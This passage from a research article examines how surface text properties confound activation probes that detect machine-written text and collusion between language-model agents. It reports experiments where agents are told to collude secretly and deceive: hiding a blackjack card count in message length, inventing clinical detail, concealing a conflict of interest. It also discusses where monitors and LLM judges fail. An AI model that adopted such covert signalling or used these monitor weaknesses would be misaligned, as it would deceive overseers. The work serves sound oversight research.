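| Feature (layer 16) | Effect of strengthening it | What activates it in real text | Where it works best |
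|---|---|---|---|
| 3608 | More complex sentences | Numbers, brackets and other scientific-looking tokens | Many domains, modern generators |
| 4645 | More assertive claims | Long stories made of common phrases | Many domains, modern generators |
| 6587 | Longer introductions | Numbered lists and step-by-step text | Many domains, modern generators |
| 8264 | Repetition of ideas | Long, wordy instructions | GPT-3.5 and later |
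| 8689 | Too many synonyms | Wordy instructions and anomalous punctuation | GPT models |
| 12390 | More complicated syntax | Linking words in discussions of research | Scientific abstracts |
| 1416 | Philosophical digressions | Missing formulas and odd punctuation | wikiHow articles |

Kuznetsov and colleagues also distinguish features by where they activate. Feature 1416 responds to individual tokens, 6587 to structural elements such as numbering, and 4645 and 8689 to the flow of ideas over longer passages. Features 3608 and 4645 transferred best across domains and generators, but both did worse than chance on text from older models such as Flan and T0. Feature 8264 was nearly perfect on text from GPT-3.5 and later models. The general features worked well on finance, medicine and encyclopedia text, less well on scientific abstracts, and worst on student essays and Yelp reviews.

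Some features that seem to affect style when steered may actually respond to formatting. Feature 3608 has one of its highest values on a school-leaver's list that degenerates into bare numbers, up to 90. Feature 6587, which lengthens introductions when steered, also responds to numbered lists. Interpretability researchers studying agents could easily mistake activation of either feature for a sign of elaborate reasoning.

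The data also contained obvious formatting differences. GPT-4o put double line breaks in almost every text, while human texts had far fewer. Many human texts had a space before each comma, which Kuznetsov and colleagues attribute to earlier preprocessing.

The researchers looked for features sensitive to length by comparing the longest tenth of the human texts in each domain with the shortest tenth. At layer 16, only two features were among the ten most affected in every domain, and neither was among the best detectors. But this test would miss a feature that length affects moderately in every domain. The same method found no features for markdown headings, although the researchers had found several by hand.

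Length might also explain part of their main result. The autoencoder features detected machine text better than the raw activations did, which they attribute to the features being more basic units. But they summed the features and averaged the activations, so only the features directly included the length of the text. A classifier could have used length to detect machine text, because the T5 and T0 models wrote much shorter texts than the others.

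### Separation with and without steering

Liang and Li also used Llama-3.1-8B to read the DetectRL texts. They averaged its activations over the last quarter of the tokens and the last eight layers, then scaled the result to a fixed length. When they fitted their method, without steering, on ChatGPT texts, the scores for human and machine text overlapped by 14.1% for Claude Instant and 18.3% for PaLM.

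They then trained a single vector to move the model's activations for the two kinds of text apart, adding it at every token in layer 11 and leaving the model's weights unchanged. With this vector, the AUROC reached 98.3% for Claude Instant and 98.9% for PaLM. At a threshold that mislabels 1% of human texts, the method detected 83.0% of the Claude Instant texts and 91.9% of the PaLM texts.

Multi-agent studies normally record activations without steering, so the unsteered results are the better guide for them. The unsteered overlap of 18.3% still indicates a large difference. It corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.97 if the overlap is the shared area under two normal curves of equal width. The rerun of Chen and colleagues' detector, also without steering, had a 17.3% overlap for PaLM and a measured AUROC of 0.972.

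Scores vary by reader model, and the ranking of models changes with the method. Chen and colleagues tested 18 models without steering, and average scores ranged from 94.7 for Llama-3.1-8B to 49.7 for GPT-Neo-2.7B. Mistral-7B scored 84.9 and Falcon-7B 80.5. With steering, Falcon-7B rose to nearly 100 and GPT-Neo-2.7B to 82.4, while a version of Mistral-7B reached only 68.5. A poor score from one method therefore doesn't show that a model's activations are unaffected by who wrote the text.

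### Which property carries the difference

A classifier that identifies machine text from activations could be using perplexity, style, length, topic or some mixture of them. On the peer reviews studied by Dugan and colleagues, a classifier based on simple surface features, such as punctuation, parts of speech and function words, reached an AUROC of 100%, as did every classifier based on activations. The researchers take the near-perfect scores as a sign of confounds in the data.

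Those surface features were less effective on the competition data, with an AUROC of 81.9% on held-out texts, compared with 97.1% for autoencoder features from the ordinary Gemma-2-2B model. On a separate test set, the figures were 77.7% and 94.2%. The activations contained more information than the surface features captured, but some of it was about subject matter. The most important features from the ordinary model included ones for HTML attributes and software licences.

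On DetectRL, topic is a less likely explanation because Chen and colleagues subtracted activations within pairs and tested on held-out domains. Wording clearly matters there. In Liang and Li's tests, a rewording attack called "polish", which preserves meaning, reduced the AUROC of their steered detector from 98.9% to 82.1% and the share of machine texts it caught at a 1% false-positive rate from 96.7% to 23.6%. But rewording can change style, length and perplexity together, so this result does not separate their effects.

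Longer texts were easier to classify in both studies. Chen and colleagues' detector scored 84.2 on texts of 64 tokens and 92.9 on texts of 256. In a separate set of texts, the steered detector's AUROC rose from 0.911 at 256 tokens to 0.994 at 1,024. Averaging over more tokens would produce this pattern even if the difference per token stayed the same.

The effect of perplexity is harder to assess, since none of these studies reports how the activation scores vary with it. The best clue comes from texts generated with a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. For models without chat training (GPT-2 and the base versions of Mistral and MPT) sampled with this penalty, Binoculars scored 50.1 and Chen and colleagues' activation detector scored 82.0. At a very low false-positive rate, Binoculars detected none of these texts and the activation detector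 detected 46.3%. For chat models, Binoculars scored 77.7 and the activation detector scored 94.9. This suggests that activations can reveal machine text even when it is not unusually predictable. But the penalty may have made the machine text less predictable than human text, and a detector fitted to such text could use that difference instead.

None of the four studies makes human and machine text match on one property and then measures how much of the difference between them remains. Kuznetsov and colleagues come close with edits that change one thing at a time, such as deleting articles, replacing words with synonyms or adding paragraph breaks between sentences. Among the features most useful for detection, some responded strongly to deleted articles and some to synonyms in every domain and for every writer, but none responded this consistently to added paragraph breaks. The study did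 not measure how much of the difference between human and machine text each edit would remove.

Dugan and colleagues tried to remove features one at a time. They took 500 human-written and 500 machine-generated texts from each of two collections and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rewrite each text to remove one described feature, such as the word "potential". They then compared the change in the detector's output with the feature's importance in the detector. The rank correlations were between 0.69 and 0.81 for peer reviews but only between 0.36 and 0.62 for the competition data.

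The rewrites also changed features they were not meant to change. They were most selective on peer reviews, where the target feature shifted by 0.63 on a normalised scale and the others by 0.07, and least selective on the competition data, where the shifts were 0.25 and 0.22. Since a language model did the rewriting, removing one sign of machine text could also have introduced others.

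## How a change in the text passes for an interaction pattern

When the text in the conditions of a multi-agent study differs in its surface properties, this can produce a difference in activations that looks like an effect of the interaction. The error is larger when the measured score responds more strongly to a property and when the conditions differ more in that property.

### The bias formula

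Suppose a study computes a score $S$ for each run, such as the output of a probe. Let $C$ be 1 in the condition of interest (collusion, for example) and 0 in the comparison condition, and let $Z$ be a surface property such as predictability. A simple linear model of the score is

$$S = \alpha + \tau C + \beta Z + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\tau$ is the interaction effect, $\beta$ is the change in the score per unit of $Z$, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else and averages zero in both conditions. Averaging the score in each condition and subtracting gives

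$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid C=1] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid C=0] = \tau + \beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the conditions in the average of $Z$. A study that reports the observed difference as the interaction effect is therefore wrong by $\beta\Delta$. The error is zero only if the score does not respond to the property or the property has the same average in both conditions.

Collecting more runs gives a more precise estimate of $\tau + \beta\Delta$, not of $\tau$. If the conditions differ in several text properties, the error is the sum of their terms, $\beta_1\Delta_1 + \beta_2\Delta_2 + \dots$, which can partly cancel. Matching the conditions on length alone could then increase the total error if the length term had been offsetting a formatting term.

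Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, analyse it for texts and their human readers. In one of their examples, machine-generated texts with factual errors also tend to contain inflammatory language, so readers' reactions to the errors may partly be reactions to the tone. They do not assume a linear model, and they show that the squared bias is at most

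$$\sigma^2\,\nu^2\,C_Y^2\,C_D^2.$$

The first factor, $\sigma^2$, is the mean squared error when predicting the outcome from the text properties the researchers measured. The second, $\nu^2$, grows when those properties predict the condition almost perfectly. The researchers have to choose $C_Y$ and $C_D$ themselves, based on how much the omitted properties would add to predicting the outcome and to balancing the conditions. If either $C_Y$ or $C_D$ is zero, the bias is zero, as in the linear case when $\beta$ or $\Delta$ is zero.

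Lin and colleagues divide the estimated effect by $\sigma\nu$ to get the robustness value, which measures how much the omitted properties would have to explain before the estimate could have the wrong sign. The same calculation could use a model's activations as the outcome, but it cannot show how much influence the unmeasured properties have.

### A probe score with no interaction effect

Suppose the interaction has no effect at all, so $\tau = 0$. Within each condition, a probe's score has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with predictability. If messages in one condition are 1.5 standard deviations more predictable, the average scores differ by $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$ standard deviations. For normally distributed scores,

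$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.2}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx 0.80,$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The probe distinguishes the conditions fairly well, but only because one of them has more predictable text.

| Difference in predictability | AUROC at a correlation of 0.2 | At 0.5 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 standard deviations | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
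| 1.5 standard deviations | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

In the M4 sample that Creanga and Dinu scored, the perplexities of human and machine text differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, which is close to the gap in the first row. In this table, a gap of that size would explain an AUROC of at most 0.63, not 0.95. But the gap between conditions in an agent study could be smaller or much larger.

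The correlation has to be calculated within each condition. Suppose a score does not depend on predictability but has a real interaction effect of 1.2 standard deviations, and the conditions again differ by 1.5 standard deviations in predictability. Pooling equal numbers of runs from both conditions would give a correlation of 0.31 between score and predictability, even though neither affects the other. A researcher who used that figure to correct for predictability would subtract part of the real effect.

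The error also depends on how a study combines the agents' scores. Rose and colleagues compute a probe score for each of the four agents in a run and combine the scores in several ways. Peak Suspicion takes the highest score, while Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest. Suppose honest agents imitate the colluders' style, so the text raises all four scores by 1.2. Peak Suspicion then rises by 1.2 and Deception Split does not change. If only the colluders' text changes, both measures usually rise. Comparing the two measures may therefore show whose activations shifted, but not whether the text or the collusion caused the shift.

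### Similarity between agents

Other studies compare activations between agents, often with the cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose each agent's activation consists of a unit vector of its own, $e_i$, and a shared style component of length $a$:

$$h_i = e_i + a\,s.$$

If $s$ is also a unit vector and all these directions are at right angles to one another, the cosine between any two agents is

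$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \frac{a^2}{1+a^2}.$$

Raising $a$ from 0.5 to 1 raises the cosine from 0.20 to 0.50. Instructing each agent separately to write in bullet points could cause this increase, even if the agents exchange nothing.

Rose and colleagues use a measure of this kind, Activation Alignment, which averages the cosines of all six pairs among four agents. The table shows its value for four versions of the example, in which two of the agents are colluders. A mixed pair has one colluder and one honest agent.

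| Style component | Colluding pair | Mixed pairs | Honest pair | Average of six | Colluding pair minus mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 0.5 for all agents | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Length 1 for all agents | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Length 1 for colluders, 0.5 for honest agents | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Length 0.5 for all, but colluders have a different style | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

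A difference in style can thus raise or lower the average, depending on which agents share it. Activation Alignment perfectly separated collusion runs from control runs for the model Qwen3-32B on the core benchmark's committee votes. On six other task families, such as reviewing code or recommending stocks, its AUROC ranged from 0.28, which means the ranking was largely reversed, to 0.71. For another model, Llama-3.1-70B, Rose and colleagues attribute the method's weaker results on these tasks to shifts whose direction varied with the type of collusion.

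Either style or chance could produce such reversals. The family with the AUROC of 0.28 had only four collusion runs that passed an audit and six control runs, which gives 24 pairs to rank.

In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) point out that Activation Alignment rises with any agreement the task induces in all agents, while a single colluding pair contributes only one of the six pairwise cosines. Their own method, J-PACT, expresses each activation vector as a weighted sum of at most 25 directions, each linked to a token in the model's vocabulary. It then measures how much more strongly two agents share these tokens with each other than with the other two agents.

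The last column of the table shows the cosines after the same kind of subtraction. This subtraction removes the effect of a style that all agents share, but a style that only the colluders share still looks like a special relationship between them.

### Trends over rounds

A measure can change from early to late rounds because the agents' contexts change, whether or not the agents are influencing each other. Suppose two agents each have 400 tokens of their own instructions, and every round adds 200 tokens to a transcript that both can see. Suppose also that an activation vector weights all tokens in the context equally, that each agent's instructions average to a unit vector specific to that agent, and that the transcript averages to a unit vector shared by both. After $r$ rounds, the length of the shared component relative to the private one is $200r/400 = r/2$, and the formula for the cosine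 applies again.

| Round | Share of the context taken up by the transcript | Cosine between the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.80 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.94 |

On a graph, this would look like two agents converging quickly and then settling into agreement. Two copies of the model that had the same instructions but only read the transcript would produce the same curve. The numbers are only illustrative, because real attention does not weight tokens equally.

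Later tokens should also become easier to predict as names and phrases recur. If predictability rises by an assumed 0.2 standard deviations per round, a score that correlates 0.8 with it rises by 1.12 standard deviations between rounds 1 and 8. The score would then distinguish the two rounds with an AUROC of 0.79.

A shared trend can make one agent's activations predict another's. Suppose a score for each agent rises by 0.4 standard deviations per round for eight rounds, and the two scores are unrelated within any single round. If researchers pool the rounds, the scores correlate at 0.46, and a linear map from one agent to the other explains about 21% of the variance. The map would work equally well on new conversations because the same trend would appear there.

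Experiments with replayed conversations show that a trend does not require a live exchange. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then asked questions at different points in a conversation and measured how well the classifier separated the right answers from the wrong ones:

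$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the classifier's score for a question with its factual answer $a_i^+$ or its non-factual answer $a_i^-$.

One script was a published conversation about whether a model is conscious. In another, a model described the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma wrote neither script and only processed the text. In both cases, the margin for questions on the topic of the conversation became negative, meaning the classifier rated the wrong answers as more factual. When the researchers recreated the conversation about consciousness live with Gemma, they found qualitatively similar changes.

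However, surface properties alone probably don't explain this shift. A general effect of longer context or more model-written text should also have moved the margin for general science questions, which stayed roughly the same over the same conversations. The content of the conversation seems to have mattered, even though nobody was responding to Gemma.

Lampinen and colleagues also replayed a script, written entirely by one model, in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. The factuality readout oscillated after a few turns. In a live debate, researchers could easily attribute the oscillation to two opponents influencing each other.

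A detector can also improve with more rounds even if the agents don't change. J-PACT's mean AUROC across four models rose from 0.78 with one round of committee discussion to 0.92 with three. In a blackjack task, where two players secretly share information about the cards, it rose from 0.88 with one round to 0.99 with seven. Molinari and Bettineschi describe this as evidence building up in what the colluding pair shares.

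But J-PACT averages its scores over the observed turns, and averaging reduces noise. If the rounds were independent, the scores normally distributed and the difference per round constant, averaging alone would raise the mean AUROC to about 0.88 in the committee task and 0.99 in the blackjack task. The interval for the committee result runs from 0.88 to 0.98, so little or no growth in sharing is needed to explain it. Successive rounds are probably correlated, though, so averaging would raise the AUROC by less, and sharing could have grown.

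### When text properties hide an effect

The bias can also have the opposite sign to the interaction effect. Suppose collusion raises a probe's score by 0.8 standard deviations, giving an AUROC of 0.71. If the colluders exchange unfamiliar codes that make their messages one standard deviation less predictable, and $\beta$ is again 0.8, the two effects cancel and the AUROC falls to 0.50. If the messages are 1.5 standard deviations less predictable, it falls to 0.39, and the honest runs appear slightly more suspicious. A null result therefore does not show that the interaction had no effect, and the true effect may be larger than the observed difference.

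Text properties can weaken a result even when they are balanced between conditions. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with predictability, and the interaction raises the score by 0.48. If both conditions have the same average predictability, the estimate of $\tau$ is unbiased, but the AUROC is only 0.63. Removing the variation due to predictability reduces the standard deviation to 0.6 and raises the AUROC to 0.71.

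J-PACT's results on the further task families may be an example of a hidden effect. Its mean AUROC there was 0.52, close to guessing, although the runs included clear attempts at collusion and supervised probes reached 0.73. The agents in these tasks have different jobs; in the code review task, for example, one developer submits code and three others review it. Molinari and Bettineschi explain that honest agents in similar roles also share concepts that the others do not, which breaks the method's assumption that honest agents are interchangeable. They also note that the method observed each agent only once in these tasks, but that can't fully explain the result, because a single round was enough for an AUROC of 0.78 in the committee task.

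### Confounders and mediators

Whether $\beta\Delta$ is an error depends on why the text differs. If the experimenters told the colluders, but not the control agents, to keep their messages short, length is a confounder. If colluders write shorter messages because they have something to hide, length is a mediator, and its effect on the activations is part of the effect of colluding.

Suppose the colluders' messages are 60 tokens shorter on average, each missing token raises the score by 0.01 standard deviations, and colluding raises it by another 0.3 in other ways. The observed difference in score is then 0.9 standard deviations, and the difference between messages of equal length is 0.3. The effect of colluding could be 0.3, 0.9 or something in between.

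| Reason for the 60-token gap | Effect of colluding | Observed difference | Difference at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding itself | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Instructions (40 tokens) and colluding (20) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Instructions alone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The recorded data could be identical in all three cases, so no statistical analysis of them can determine which row applies. The experimenters have to know what made the messages shorter. In the middle case, neither comparison gives the right answer, so they would have to rerun the study with the same instruction to be brief given to the control agents.

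Holding a mediator fixed can also introduce a new bias. Suppose control messages average 100 tokens in easy scenarios and 160 in hard ones, and collusion shortens messages by 60 tokens in both. If we compare only 100-token messages, we are comparing collusion in hard scenarios with honest discussion in easy ones. Any effect of difficulty on the activations would then look like an effect of collusion.

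In one game of the blackjack task, the colluders used message length as their secret signal. One of them, the counter, tracks the cards and hints to a partner whether the remaining ones are favourable. The pair agreed that a short, neutral comment meant an unfavourable count, a single remark with a personal touch meant a neutral count, and two connected sentences meant a favourable count. Making the counter's messages equally long would have removed most of the communication that the experiment was designed to study.

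The same message can also affect two readers differently. Across all the codes in this task, Molinari and Bettineschi looked for tokens associated with the correct count in the partner's activations at the end of the counter's message. They found them in 41% to 62% of hands, depending on the count. When the same player had honest instructions and read the same message, they found tokens for any given count in at most 10% of hands. In the linear model, this means that $\beta$ itself differs between conditions:

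$$S = \alpha + \tau C + \beta Z + \delta CZ + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\delta$ is the extra effect that a text property has on a colluding reader. Subtracting the same length effect from both conditions would be wrong, because length carries meaning in only one of them.

Vocabulary in the blackjack task is harder to classify. The instructions forbid the counter to use words such as "hot", "cold" and "edge" and require new wording in every hand, but tell honest players to chat naturally. In one published example, an honest player asks whether the deck is "running cold". Avoiding such words is part of the behaviour of interest in a study of how colluders hide, but a side effect of the prompt in a study of how the partner decodes the signal.

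### Which comparison fits the question

Lin and colleagues distinguish two effects a text attribute can have. The natural effect includes everything that usually accompanies the attribute, while the isolated effect keeps the distribution of the rest of the text the same in both conditions. Studies of interacting models can reasonably aim to measure either, since neither is the correct one in general.

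| Question | Text differences that count as part of the effect | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Can a monitor detect collusion from activations? | Those that colluding causes | Collusion and control runs whose instructions differ only in what collusion requires |
| Do activations reveal collusion beyond the surface of the text? | None in surface properties | Messages matched on those properties |
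| Does the pattern depend on a reply from this particular partner? | Only the content that answers the reader | The original messages and messages from a shuffled-partner control |
| How does a model respond to people as opposed to other models? | All that normally come with the writer | Unaltered messages from people and models |

A monitor can legitimately use a cue such as shorter messages if colluders in real use also write shorter messages. But a detector that relies on this cue could fail as soon as colluders write at normal length, and its AUROC on the original benchmark would not reveal this weakness. The people who run the monitor therefore have reason to ask the second question in the table as well as the first.

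An isolated effect also depends on which messages the researchers average over. Lin and colleagues consider averaging over all the texts in a collection or only over those that have the attribute. If collusion changes activations strongly in short messages and hardly at all in long ones, the average effect will be larger over the short messages that colluders typically write than over all messages. Two studies could then correctly report different effects from the same recordings.

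## What published multi-agent studies have ruled out

A study can rule out a feature of the text as an explanation by keeping that feature the same in both conditions. NARCBench keeps the scenario and the agents' names the same, and probably the model that writes the messages, but the colluders' instructions and the messages still differ. Molinari and Bettineschi add a comparison in which the same agent reads the same conversation under honest instructions. A third study, of group discussions, measures only the text the agents produce.

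### How NARCBench varies its scenarios

Rose and colleagues divide the benchmark into three tiers. The core tier has 50 committee scenarios from 17 domains, including medical ethics, auditing and sport. The transfer tier has six scenarios in each of six task families, which replace the committee vote with work such as reviewing code or reporting news. The last tier has 20 blackjack sessions. Every scenario has a collusion run, in which two of the four agents collude, and a control run.

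The core scenarios were written by hand so that no recurring phrase would mark the collusion runs. The motive for colluding, the name of the private channel and the labels of the options vary, but both runs of a scenario use the same four names. Some honest agents have an aggressive persona so that a probe cannot learn to treat forceful language as a sign of collusion.

For each model, they train a probe on core collusion runs to distinguish colluders from honest agents. Five methods then combine the four agents' probe scores or activation vectors into one score per run. To test on the core tier, they hold out one domain at a time and train on the other 16. To test on the transfer and blackjack tiers, they train on the whole core tier, with no further training.

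Subject matter is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results. A probe that had learned to associate collusion with talk of a patient's prognosis would fail on insurance claims. But instructions to collude could change the messages similarly in every domain, for example by making them more insistent, and testing on a new domain would not reveal this.

### Detection scores by tier

The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five methods, with the mean in brackets for the two tiers outside the training data.

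| Model | Core | Transfer | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 (0.87) | 0.99–1.00 (1.00) |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 (0.78) | 0.99–1.00 (1.00) |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 (0.75) | 0.76–1.00 (0.92) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 (0.64) | 0.40–0.99 (0.71) |

The transfer figures for GPT-OSS-20B cover only three of the six families, because the model produced no usable collusion runs in the others. Qwen3-32B's transfer scores were lower in larger groups, ranging from 0.45 to 0.64 with two colluders among eight agents.

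On the transfer tier, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught 38% of the collusion runs at a false-positive rate of 1%, so the high AUROCs there do not mean that a monitor could rely on the detectors. The tier has only 36 control runs, and a single false alarm would be a rate of 2.8%, so the 38% is in effect the share caught with no false alarms. On blackjack, Activation Alignment caught every collusion run at the same nominal 1% false-positive rate.

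Good performance on the transfer tier makes it less likely that the probe depends on exact phrases from the core prompts. However, the colluders in every tier have instructions to work secretly with a partner. A probe that detected such instructions would also transfer, even if the agents' interaction had no effect on its score.

### What still differs between collusion and control runs

Rose and colleagues record each agent's activations at the last token of its public message. By then, the context contains the agent's system prompt, the discussion so far and the message itself. A difference in any of these can change the recorded activations.

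The system prompts differ most clearly. In a published example about a liver transplant, a colluder is instructed to dispute the scoring method, invent clinical detail and conceal a donor's interest in one of the patients, while an honest agent is instructed to check the scores and ask for evidence. These two prompts are similar in length, at roughly 160 and 150 words. In the code review example, however, the colluders' prompts have almost 80 words each and the honest reviewer's has 27.

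To limit the effect of the prompts, the researchers kept the collusion instructions out of the user prompt, which presents the task and the discussion. For the final vote, they also gave all four agents in a run the same user prompt. But the core activations come from the three rounds of discussion before the vote. In those rounds, the agents take turns responding to the discussion so far, so their user prompts probably differ.

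Even the prompt for the final vote differs between the conditions. The wording around the transcript is fixed, but the transcript contains the full public discussion, which two colluders helped write in one run and four honest agents wrote in the other.

Private messages are another possible difference, since only the colluders have read them. The description of the recorded text mentions the system prompt, user prompt and public message but not private messages, so it is unclear whether these remain in a core colluder's context. They must be available in some form in the software deployment family, because the colluders' instructions there refer to the private channel for details of the plan.

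The order of the agents could also affect what the probe learns. Colluders always occupy the first two of the four positions in a core collusion run. If the agents speak in that order, colluders will have seen less of each round than honest agents have when their activations are recorded. This could help a probe tell the two roles apart, but it could not explain the difference between collusion and control runs, because the order would be the same in both.

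In the blackjack task, every message has to end with the player's bet, so the last token, where the vector is recorded, is a number or next to one. The instructions set a betting range of $15 to $75 for honest players but $15 to $25 for one of the colluders. Part of the difference in activations could therefore come from the bets.

### Which runs count and who wrote them

Some agents instructed to collude did not. Rose and colleagues kept a core collusion run only if both colluders voted for their assigned option and their messages showed signs of coordination. This left 36 of the 50 collusion runs, which they compared with all 50 control runs.

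The filter gives cleaner labels, but it also selects runs partly by their text. If half of the colluders write insistent messages, half write ordinary ones, and the filter keeps more of the insistent group, the remaining collusion runs will differ more from the control runs than the full set did. The control runs were not filtered in a comparable way, and 14 of them no longer have a matching collusion run.

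The appendices imply, but don't state, that each model wrote the messages it later processed. They list the hardware used to generate text and record activations for each model, and they explain that the GPT-OSS-20B results are missing because of that model's refusals and failed attempts. They also refer to core data "generated" by Qwen3-32B.

If this reading is correct, the reader and the generator have the same weights in both conditions, so the AUROC cannot reflect a difference between a model's own text and text by a person or another model. The agents' instructions could still make the messages differ in predictability between conditions.

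### Why the null probe cannot reveal a text difference

As a check, Rose and colleagues split honest agents randomly into two halves and trained a "null probe" to tell the halves apart, which it could not do. They argue that if the main result were a general artefact of their procedure, the null probe would have succeeded too.

The check can reveal some mistakes. For instance, if the same conversations had been in both the training and test data, even a probe trained on random labels might have scored above chance.

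But a random split removes exactly the difference that a text confound needs. Suppose a probe responds only to message length. Colluders average 140 tokens, honest agents average 100, and both have a standard deviation of 20. If lengths are normally distributed, the probe will distinguish colluders from honest agents with an AUROC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{40/20}{\sqrt2}\right) \approx 0.92.$$

Two random halves of the honest agents will both average about 100 tokens, so the null probe will score about 0.50. In the bias formula, the random split sets $\Delta$ to zero, however large $\beta$ is. The null probe would get the same score whether the main probe had detected collusion, message length or the system prompt.

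### What the public text reveals without activations

A text-only classifier would show how much of the difference is detectable in the messages. Rose and colleagues report no such baseline using length, perplexity or word counts. Their only text-based comparison has language models judge the blackjack players' public conversation.

A judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict has an AUROC of $(1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR})/2$, where TPR is the share of collusion runs it flags and FPR is the share of control runs it flags. The last column of the table shows this value, calculated from the reported counts.

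| Judge | Information given | Collusion runs flagged (of 20) | Control runs flagged (of 20) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None about card counting | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of the threat | 3 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description and blackjack examples | 2 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples from the core tier | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None about card counting | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
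| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the threat | 19 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and blackjack examples | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples from the core tier | 11 | 0 | 0.78 |

Claude Sonnet 5, given a description and blackjack examples, separated the runs perfectly from the public text alone. The messages contain enough information to identify collusion, so a probe's AUROC of 1.00 does not show that the activations contain anything more.

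According to the paper, this judge had help that the probes lacked. With only core examples, which are closer to the probes' training data, it caught 11 of the 20 collusion runs. That supports the paper's practical claim that probes can find collusion where a general text monitor misses it. But a judge's failure does not rule out a surface difference in the text, since a language model asked to look for suspicious behaviour may ignore a small but consistent difference in length or phrasing.

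The researchers say that colluders and honest agents write substantively different things on the core and transfer tiers. A text classifier might also do well there, and without that comparison readers cannot tell how much the activations add beyond the text.

### Collusion without collusion instructions

Rose and colleagues ran one further experiment, in which no agent had instructions to collude. They used an environment by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two agents accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A bug cuts the messages short, so neither agent receives enough information to check the other's work, but they sometimes accept it anyway. At least one agent counted as colluding in 229 of the 480 rounds.

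The probe, trained on core runs by Qwen3-32B, did much worse here.

| Method | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | Full activation vectors, ordered by probe score | 0.73 |
| Activation Alignment | Full activation vectors | 0.64 |
| Deception Split | Probe scores | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry Probe | Probe scores | 0.50 |
| Peak Suspicion | Probe scores | 0.49 |

The three methods that use only probe scores perform at chance. We would expect this if the probe mainly detected secret instructions, because there were none to detect. But the task was also new and involved two agents instead of four, and either change could have lowered the methods' performance.

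The labels are also uncertain. Another model found explicit reasoning about collusion in only two of the 229 rounds, and the researchers say that some agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded. If few of the rounds involved collusion, even a perfect collusion detector would score near 0.5.

The text could also explain the remaining signal. An agent that accepts work writes something different from one that rejects it, and methods that use full vectors could pick up that difference. If acceptances were more common in late rounds, context length could contribute too.

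A second experiment, in which GPT-OSS-120B agents could share a solution on a message board, gave AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.74, but it had only four positive cases and about 149 negative ones. With so few positives, the AUROC of a probe performing at chance would have a standard error of about 0.15. The probe also came from Qwen3-32B, whose vectors have 5,120 numbers. The researchers had to cut these to 2,880 to fit GPT-OSS-120B, although there is no reason to expect the same position to represent the same thing in both models.

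Despite these gaps, the NARCBench probes do separate collusion runs from control runs, and a probe that responds to secret instructions would be useful to a monitor who cannot see them. But the experiments have not tested whether the activations contain a sign of collusion beyond the instructions and the wording of the messages.

### The same conversation under different instructions

Molinari and Bettineschi rule out one of these explanations by changing only the system prompt. They ran NARCBench's core scenarios with DeepSeek-V4-Flash playing every agent. They then gave each colluder's user prompt, including the discussion, to the same model with an honest agent's system prompt.

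To interpret the activations, they used the Jacobian lens, a method by Gurnee and colleagues that links an intermediate vector to words the model is disposed to produce. For layer $\ell$, the lens averages how a small change in the vector at one position would change the final-layer vectors at that position and later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

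Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, normalising the result and applying the model's output matrix gives a score for every token. An agent counts as "holding" a concept if one of the concept's words is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of 20 middle layers. The "J-space" is the set of vectors that can be made by combining a small number of token directions.

Just before the reply, 86 of the 100 colluders held a word connected with misrepresentation, concealment or remorse, compared with 33 under honest instructions. The difference was clearest for remorse, with 51 colluders holding a related word, compared with 3 under honest instructions.

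The public discussion was identical in the two versions, so its length, formatting and wording cannot explain the difference. The agent's next message cannot explain it either, because the agent had not yet written it. This is much stronger evidence against a surface explanation than a comparison of separate collusion and control runs.

Predictability is harder to rule out, because a colluder instructed to support Patient B may predict its partner's arguments for Patient B better than an honest agent would, even though the messages are the same.

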